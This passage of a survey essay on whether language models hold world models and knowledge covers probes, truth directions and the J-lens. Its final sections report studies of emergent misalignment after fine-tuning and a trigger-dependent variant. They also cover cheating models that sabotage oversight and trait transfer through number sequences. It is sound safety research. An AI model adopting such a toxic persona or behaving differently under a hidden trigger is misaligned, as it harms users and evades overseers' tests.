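Language models learn from text about the real world, which has a much larger hidden state. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on the activations of Meta's Llama-2 as it processed names. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places and the years historical figures died. More flexible probes did hardly any better, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly.

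Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on about 39,600 places and 37,500 people using fixed word vectors, such as word2vec's. The Llama-2 probes had accounted for 88–91% of the variation in the correct answers, while averaged word vectors accounted for 50–59% for places and 42–57% for years of death. Much of the gap came from names that several people or places share. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia entries closed most of the gap, and matched a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on years of death.

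Barenholtz also found that the language models' advantage lay mostly in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. A probe that can detect only that a city is in Japan can predict the average position of Japanese cities and score well on a worldwide test, even if it can't tell whether Sapporo is north of Osaka. Within countries and centuries, probes on every kind of vector ordered the items poorly. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such maps. It shows that if a continuous variable such as latitude affects which words occur together, a linear probe can recover that variable from word vectors built from co-occurrence counts.

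This evidence is much weaker than the Othello evidence because it comes only from probes, and because a list of coordinates doesn't have to update as events unfold.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, object that predicting legal moves is too easy a test. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

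One proposed test uses the fact that two sequences leading to the same state must allow the same continuations. Suppose two taxis have the same destination, and one reaches a corner by going east and then north while the other goes north and then east. Any onward route that is legal for one taxi is legal for the other. Researchers have the network generate 30 continuations after the first route, then check whether it gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second. The network fails if even one turn does not meet that threshold. A second test checks that the network allows different continuations after routes that lead to different states.

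The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "NE" or "S". The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some transformers were trained on shortest routes, some on the shortest routes under varying traffic, and some on random walks. Nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible.

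The researchers then introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. They ran the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on the random games and the other on games from human championships.

| Training data | Passed the same-state test | Valid sequences, no detours | Valid sequences, 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 8% |
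| Taxi, shortest routes in traffic | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 97% |

For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid journeys fell to 69% when detours replaced 1% of turns. The network trained on random walks was far more robust, with 74% of its journeys still valid when detours replaced 75% of turns.

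Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, adding a street only when a route required one that doesn't exist. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, the map looked much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

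The same-state test is strict, though, so a score of 50% is compatible with a low error rate. The test checks each pair of routes on 30 continuations of 20 turns, or 600 turns in total. If each turn independently had a 0.1% chance of failing the check, a pair would pass only 55% of the time (0.999⁶⁰⁰).

#### A faithful map that the network misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations when the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. A probe given a legal turn identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time, so the network also represents how streets connect. To test whether the network uses the map, they edited its representation of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the turn from the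 new position to the destination in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they inserted random intersections.

They trace the errors to superposition. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens, so another intersection with an overlapping direction can become more active. Training almost never includes such rides. States at least 60 turns into a ride and 20 or more from the destination make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the test used to draw the map. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions.

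This also changes how to interpret the same-state test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the activations identified the correct shared intersection after both routes. The network had represented the state correctly and made its errors later, while following the continuation. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position at every turn, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence for their explanation, but the score is still nearly a third short of perfect, so either the correction is incomplete or there are other causes.

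Their defence doesn't apply to the two networks trained on shortest routes. By the same nine-in-ten standard, only 12.7% of intersections were identifiable from the activations of one network and 17.1% from those of the other. The original conclusion therefore holds for these two networks, but is wrong for the one whose distorted map became its best-known illustration.

The training objective can help too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state. Trained on the random walks, it produced a map more consistent with the real one. Beckmann and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network of the same size and found that this training raised the accuracy for connecting streets from 81.9% to 94.8%, but success under detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

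### Orbits without Newton

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

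They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a network that already relied on Newtonian mechanics should learn this from a few examples. Its predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best fitted those predictions, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

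Two replies in 2026 dispute what this shows. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the further training damaged the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the further training made the network discard quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. They recovered the inverse-square relation by using linear probes on the unchanged network. Across their tests, such probes reached correlations above 0.90 with the true quantities, while methods that retrain the network could fall to about 0.05.

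Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, in *From Kepler to Newton*, instead blame the design of the original network. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and its token vectors captured this only roughly. They used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly, accounting for about 99.9% of its variation, and the dimensions less well.

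The result with two positions is less impressive than it looks. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

If a coordinate goes from 3.0 to 3.2, it would next reach 3.4 without any force. If it reaches 3.35 instead, the sun's pull accounts for the 0.05 difference. Any network that predicts 3.35 from the first two numbers therefore contains nearly all the information required to recover the force with a linear probe. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg want to exclude this kind of trivial success.

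The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately than the "Newtonian" one, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's ellipses are a true model of these orbits, and they suit the training task better than a force law does. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Keplerian model would fail in situations unlike those in training, where a force law would still apply, but they didn't test this.

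### Models that suffice for the training task

Most of these results are compatible if networks learn as much about the world as their training task rewards. A network trained only on shortest routes never needs to know what happens after a wrong turn. Random walks include wrong turns, so a network trained on them gains from tracking its position everywhere. In a 2025 study that supports this idea, Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned Othello and trained it to output the full board. The boards it produced were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

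The more varied datasets were also larger, which confounds the comparisons between kinds of training data. There were 91 million random walks but 2.9 million shortest routes. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the network trained on 31 million routes in traffic did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. However, no experiment has varied coverage while keeping size fixed.

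The rule-learning and pattern views are also compatible here. Vafa and colleagues cite an analysis that found Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", as language models seem to do in arithmetic. Many narrow rules can together produce a correct representation of the board, which later layers then use. The network would then have a world model in the sense defined above, even without a compact version of the rules for updating the board.

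An experiment with road closures could show whether a network relies on one general map or on many separate responses. Researchers would train some networks on shortest routes through a city and others on random walks through the same city, with the same number of turns in each case. Each ride would begin with a notice such as "closed: intersection 88, north", and the route would avoid that street. In training, the notices would cover 90% of streets, and the rest would always stay open. The test would close one of these always-open streets on rides whose usual route passes through it.

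If a network uses one map for every ride, it should avoid these streets nearly as reliably as those it has seen closed. Editing its internal position to a corner next to the closed street should also make it turn away, which would show that the notice affects the route by way of the map. If the network has instead learned a separate response to each closure, it should drive through these streets. This design needs no further training, so it avoids the objection to the orbit study, and it keeps the amount of data equal. If only the random-walk network passed, it would confirm that coverage determines whether a network learns a general map. If neither passed, even the accurate map that Beckmann and colleagues found would be a model for only one task.

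## What can be said about what an opaque model knows

A network can contain an accurate map of Manhattan and still fail to navigate the city, so it is hard to say whether the network "knows" Manhattan. People often make similar claims about language models, such as that a model knows Paris is in France or that it knew its answer was false. Nobody can follow every step by which a large model produces a sentence, so these claims need some other support. How much support they need depends on what is hidden and on what "knows" means.

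### Kinds of opacity

Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, called a process opaque to people who do not know all the steps that bear on whether to trust its result. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all those steps. Large language models are essentially opaque to humans. A person who checked one multiplication per second would need more than 30 years to check a billion, and a large model performs billions for every token. People therefore can't claim to know that a model's answer is true because they followed every step that produced it. They can still have other grounds for accepting the answer, such as when a proof checker has verified a proof too long to read. They can also make claims about a single internal state, because testing one state doesn't require examining every step.

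Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes between knowing a system's algorithm, knowing how its code implements that algorithm, and knowing what happened in a particular run. Each gap blocks a different claim about a neural network:

- **The algorithm.** Without it, nobody can say whether the model works p out by a general rule or recalls it, or whether it would get a neighbouring case right. Researchers have the algorithm for some networks that do modular addition, but not for any large language model as a whole.
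- **The implementation.** Without it, a claim such as "these neurons store p" has no support. A network's program code mostly describes how to multiply matrices, so the informative part of the implementation is in the weights.
- **The run.** Without it, nobody can say that the model used p to give this answer. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet usually has no record of its activations.

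Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is usually link uncertainty, not opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of strong evidence connecting what the model has picked up to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about. Doctors have good independent evidence that the look of a skin lesion indicates melanoma, so a network that classifies photographs of lesions can help them understand the disease even if they can't read its weights. By contrast, a complete explanation of the weights of the blood-test classifier that recognised students would reveal what it had learned, but this still wouldn't be knowledge of the disease. Link uncertainty therefore prevents us from concluding that a model knows something about a disease just because it has found a reliable regularity.

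### What knowing would require

Machine-learning researchers often use "knowledge" loosely. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses it as shorthand for the real-world information encoded in a model's weights. Philosophers, by contrast, have traditionally held that someone knows p only if they believe p, p is true, and the belief is not true merely by luck. An encyclopaedia contains a lot of information but knows nothing in this sense, because it has no beliefs.

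In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein set out what would count as a belief in a language model. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict words can't track the truth. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still track the truth in some domains because it helps. But the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on a language model. An economist can pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, whereas a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for something that marks sentences as true or false. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

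- **Accuracy.** The marks should mostly be right on simple, settled claims that the model has had every chance to learn. Disputed claims, such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", can't serve as test cases.
- **Coherence.** A sentence and its negation should get opposite marks, and two phrasings of the same claim should get the same one. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.
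- **Uniformity.** One method of reading the marks should work for cities, numbers and people alike.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the marks when it produces its output. Suppose a model advises a thrifty buyer to choose a $50 record player over a $75 one. If researchers edit its mark for "75 is bigger than 50" to false, the advice should get worse.

Accuracy and coherence together still don't distinguish truth from similar properties. The property "true and easy to verify online" would match truth on almost any usable test set, and "most Westerners believe it" might too. Use is the hardest standard to test because a model's output also depends on its goals. True beliefs would be equally useful to an honest model and a deceptive one, but their outputs would differ.

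Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they require uniformity partly for convenience. A model might track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use a method tested on one subject to read its beliefs about another.

Understanding requires more than knowledge. According to Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a system understands a property of a target if it meets three conditions. It must contain an internal model that tracks the property without memorising the data, stable "bridge principles" must connect the model's terms to the target, and the system must be able to derive predictions from the model. Understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe, who used his tables to predict planets' positions over short periods, understood their orbits less well than Kepler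 did, and Kepler understood them less well than Newton did.

Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that deep networks often have understanding of this kind, but that it falls short of the scientific ideal. Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the target, they don't derive their regularities from deeper ones, and their competence is spread over many fragments that are each reliable only locally. Freeborn cites a small network that Gary Marcus trained only on even numbers to return its input unchanged. It succeeded on other even numbers nearby but failed on odd ones. Freeborn's fragments are pieces of competence, whereas the fractures that Kumar and colleagues described are duplicated parts of a network, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

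Freeborn doesn't apply the account to language models in detail. That would require asking first whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of what the language describes. But the hypothesis suggests that, if competence is fragmentary, a claim that a model knows p should specify the range of questions on which it can use p.

### The search for an internal mark of truth

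One way to look for beliefs is to train a probe on sentences labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell built such probes using training sentences that contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein retested the probes and added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were detecting something that correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences.

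#### Consistency without labels

Labels also limit a probe to what people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them by using the logic of negation. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activation for each.
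2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" case and the average "No" activation from every "No" case, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second, a probe could minimise the loss by always answering 0.5. With it, such a probe has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while a probe that gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the second case.

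Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The method doesn't determine which side of its probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also put questions with wrong answers in front of the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Apparently the activations still contained the right answers when the model was giving wrong ones.

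Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss formula can't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, the loss is zero if the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Zero is the lowest possible loss, and the probe reaches it because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find one that does, so they also ran experiments on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

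The task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt reduced the probes' accuracy on the reviews to chance. Depending on their random starting values, many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose opinions everybody copies, and stated her opinion of each review. The probes then learned Alice's opinion instead of the reviews' sentiment. In a topic-classification task, almost half of the probes still learned Alice's position for the examples about companies, even though the prompt explained it only in general terms.

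*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why this happens. The method's second step removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the final word, but the most prominent feature that remains may or may not be truth. A plot of Chinchilla's activations still showed the reviews' sentiment, though less prominently than the added words. The experiments therefore count against the method without showing that the model lacked the information. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in more sophisticated methods, because the beliefs of a character in the text can satisfy the same consistency rules as what the model represents as true.

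#### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to labelled data but chose it more carefully. They studied Meta's Llama-2 models using simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", along with negations and combinations. To find where truth might be represented, they replaced activations from the Chicago sentence with those from the true sentence "The city of Toronto is in Canada". Replacing them at the end of the sentence, around the full stop, moved the model towards answering "TRUE".

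In the activations Marks and Tegmark examined, true and false statements on a single topic separated clearly. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and used the resulting direction as a probe. They report that such probes work on topics the probes weren't trained on. Changing activations along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

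The data make it less plausible that the probes detect likely text rather than truth. Among affirmative statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability Llama-2-70B assigned to the text, but among negated statements the correlation was −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false.

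Negation still caused trouble. In some layers, the direction that separated true from false affirmative statements was roughly perpendicular to the one for negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model may represent both truth and the close association between two things, such as Paris and France. A toy example shows how this could work:

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
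| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Poland | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Poland | 1 | −1 |

For the two affirmative statements, the true activation minus the false one is (2, 2). For the two negated statements, it is (2, −2), which is perpendicular to (2, 2). A probe along (2, 2) therefore gives both negated statements a reading of 0 and can't distinguish the true one from the false one. Averaging the two differences gives (2, 0), a direction that tracks truth whether or not the statement is negated. So a probe can fail on negations even though the model has a direction for truth, and training the probe on more varied data can fix this.

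Larger models did better on uniformity. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. This is good evidence for something close to a mark of truth for simple, uncontroversial facts. The evidence doesn't extend to disputed claims, where such a mark would be most useful. If a probe marks a disputed claim as true, the test data can't show whether it is responding to truth or to "scientists accept this", because the two coincided on every example.

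### Reading words from the J-space

Researchers use a truth probe to answer a question they have chosen in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, starts instead from what a model could say. It examines which internal states would make the model more likely to use a given word, now or later in the text, and whether the model also reasons with those states. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

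The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, it records how much each number in the model's final vector would change if one number in a middle layer rose very slightly. The slopes differ from one text to another, because the later layers are not linear. The researchers therefore averaged them over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of positions in which the final vector is at the same place as the activation or further on. For each layer, this gives a matrix

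J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), with t′ ≥ t.

They multiply an activation h by J, normalise the result, and multiply it by W, the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token:

scores = W × norm(J × h).

Suppose activations have only two numbers. The slope from the first number to the first number in the final vector is 3 in one text and 1 in another, so the average is 2. If the average slope for the second number is 1 and the remaining slopes are zero, h = (1.5, 0.5) becomes (3, 0.5). If W scores "spider" by the first number and "ant" by the second, "spider" scores higher. Averaging matters because a state may lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Only a state that tends to promote the word across many texts gets a high average slope.

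An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats a middle layer as if it were the last. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) compares it with the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26 of 34. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" ranked higher.

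Every token in the vocabulary gets its own direction in this way. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions could together describe almost any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative strengths. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active at once, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Readings were meaningful from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

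### What the Spanish-to-French swap changed

The J-lens also allows interventions, such as swapping the strengths of two directions in an activation. If an activation consists of 3 times the "Spanish" direction, 0.5 times the "French" direction, and a remainder, the swap produces 0.5 times "Spanish", 3 times "French", and the same remainder.

The researchers made this swap while Claude read questions about a Spanish passage that never names its language. The model then answered that the language was French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it, and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency used before the euro. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

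The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, so finding a word there is not enough to show that the model is using it. A word's absence also doesn't show that the model isn't using the information. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although the J-lens showed no number. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readings. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke lines.

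Further results suggest that the J-space has a special role in reports and inferences. The researchers built directions for concepts by another method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. After Claude had silently chosen an item from a category such as sports, swapping the inside part for another item's put that item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the outside part.

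They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

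The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available for speech and reasoning in the brain. Their claim is about what information the model can access and report, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

This complicates the standard of use. After the swap, Claude says the passage is French but continues it in Spanish, so there is no single language that the model believes the passage to be in. Naming the language and continuing the passage use separate routes, which is hard to see without a swap because the two normally agree. When we cite evidence that a model uses p, we therefore have to specify what it uses p for.

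### Limits, replication and reservations

The J-lens names only concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, shows up as two separate words. The readings are also an unordered list, so they don't show how the model relates "spider", "legs" and "eight", and some make no sense to the researchers. The swaps often fail too. In a test that used one concept for different questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent, the expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Failures were most common when the original concept was weak in the J-space before the swap.

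Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda, finds the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling. With two colleagues, he built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 short texts. They reproduced the results on translation and misspelt words, and found that swaps had a weak effect on what the model reports. Their experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because the model is less capable.

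For questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads through France to the answer Paris, they found that swapping the vector for the answer worked better than swapping the one for the intermediate step. The vectors for France and Paris may overlap, in which case changing one partly changes the other and the experiment isn't evidence of reasoning. Nanda thinks their questions were too easy and doesn't believe overlap explains Anthropic's results. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which overlap alone wouldn't predict.

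Nanda expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them, since it will miss some concepts and produce false positives. Experiments are harder to interpret when the model writes at length, because suppressing a direction may just stop the model from writing a particular word, which then changes everything it writes afterwards. The tokeniser also affects what researchers can see. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and one that means "what does it mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences such as puns. When Nanda's group steered the model away from such tokens, it recognised puns less often, though the group tried only a few prompts.

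Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents, and a transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass. They also consider 25 concepts at once a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. Further analysis by Anthropic suggested that many of the 25 are facets of the same idea, and that there are about six distinct ideas overall.

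Their most relevant reservation is that the evidence for self-monitoring is preliminary. They want tests of whether the J-space encodes how confident the model is and where its knowledge ends. They also recall that a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it did so. A model may therefore be able to report an answer without being able to report how it reached it.

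### Which claims the evidence permits

Some uses of "knows" require no look inside. If a model gives the right answer when people ask directly, rephrase the question, negate it or bury it in a longer problem, then "it knows that Paris is in France" is a fair summary of what it can do. Behaviour supports that claim only for the kinds of question that people have tried. Claims about what is going on inside need more, and the evidence for them varies:

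| Claim | What would justify it | Best current case |
|---|---|---|
| The model's states carry the information that p | A probe that works on varied new examples and beats suitable baselines | The position of the discs in Othello-GPT |
| The model used p to reach this answer | Changing that state changes the answer accordingly | Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes Claude's answer about the legs of a web-spinning animal from 8 to 6 |
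| The model can report p and reason from it | One change alters both reports and inferences | The language of a passage in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| The model believes p, in one sense that covers all subjects | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use together | None yet; simple facts in the largest Llama-2 come closest |

Knowledge in the philosophers' sense requires a belief that is true for the right reasons, so it is at least as hard to establish as the last claim in the table. Sullivan's problem also applies, because researchers may fully trace how a model reliably uses a state without anyone having shown that the state tracks the disease rather than something correlated with it in the data.

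Looking inside a model rarely justifies the claim that it does *not* know p. A probe may fail because its training data were too narrow, and the J-lens showed no number while Claude was breaking lines correctly.

In the experiment with wrongly answered questions, the probe stayed accurate while the model's answers got worse. This shows that the activations still contained information from which a probe could recover the right answer, but not that the model knew the truth and said something else. To support that claim, researchers would have to show that the probe was reading what the model itself treats as true, since the probes trained on the film reviews had learned Alice's opinion. They would also have to show that the model normally relies on that state when it answers.

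## Whether looking inside predicts behaviour on new inputs

Most of the experiments so far explain behaviour researchers had already seen. If a model's internal states cause its behaviour, reading them should also help predict what it will do on new inputs. The hardest cases come from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset), because it sometimes changes how the model behaves on subjects far from that dataset's own.

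### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. Because the educational code was still insecure, the change seems to depend on what an answer implies about whoever would give it. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) mentions a variant in which a model learned to write insecure code only after a trigger. That model was misaligned only when the trigger was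 present, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice did not cause it. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for ten quick ways to get money, and the model trained on wrong car advice begins its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even though it gives the model only a score for each answer and no malicious text to imitate.

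The rate of misaligned answers depends on the training data, the questions and the grader. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues got 40% misaligned answers from a 14-billion-parameter model, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers to 26.8% of prompts on other subjects after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

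### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million entries:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 entries whose activation had risen most.
2. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.
3. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

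The most powerful entry was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. They argue that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training. Strengthening a bad character lowers the error on the new data by making wrong advice more likely, but that character also behaves badly elsewhere. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The web documents that matched these features contained recurring stories about villains and domination.

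All of this explains a change that Betley and colleagues had already reported. The rise in the toxic persona entry also separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, but this result is partly circular because the researchers had chosen that entry for rising in misaligned models.

Two of Wang and colleagues' results come closer to prediction. When they mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad data. The misalignment score was still zero at that point, and rose only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore gave early warning that the data was bad, but it could just as well have been a false alarm about the model trained on the 5% mixture. The other result concerns a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature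 was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because they knew which misbehaviour to look for and a grader could detect it easily.

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, can be used before fine-tuning to predict how it will change a model's traits. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and the difference between its activations gives a direction for the trait. They can then measure how far a training set would push the model along that direction. If the dataset's answers average 2.5 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answers to the same questions average 0.5, the projected push is 2. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), answers written in an evil character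 had a larger projected push than merely incorrect advice, and the model trained on them showed the trait more strongly. This prediction can be made before training, but anyone who read the two datasets would probably have made the same one.

However, inspecting the training data isn't always enough to predict a model's behaviour. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, a difference that the insecure-code data can't predict because it was the same for every copy. The paper conjectures that the representations behind the effect break and recover during the original training. If so, an internal measurement could predict the difference.

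### Traits passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. In their main experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to owls and fine-tune a second copy of the model, the "student", on what remains, after which the student also prefers owls.

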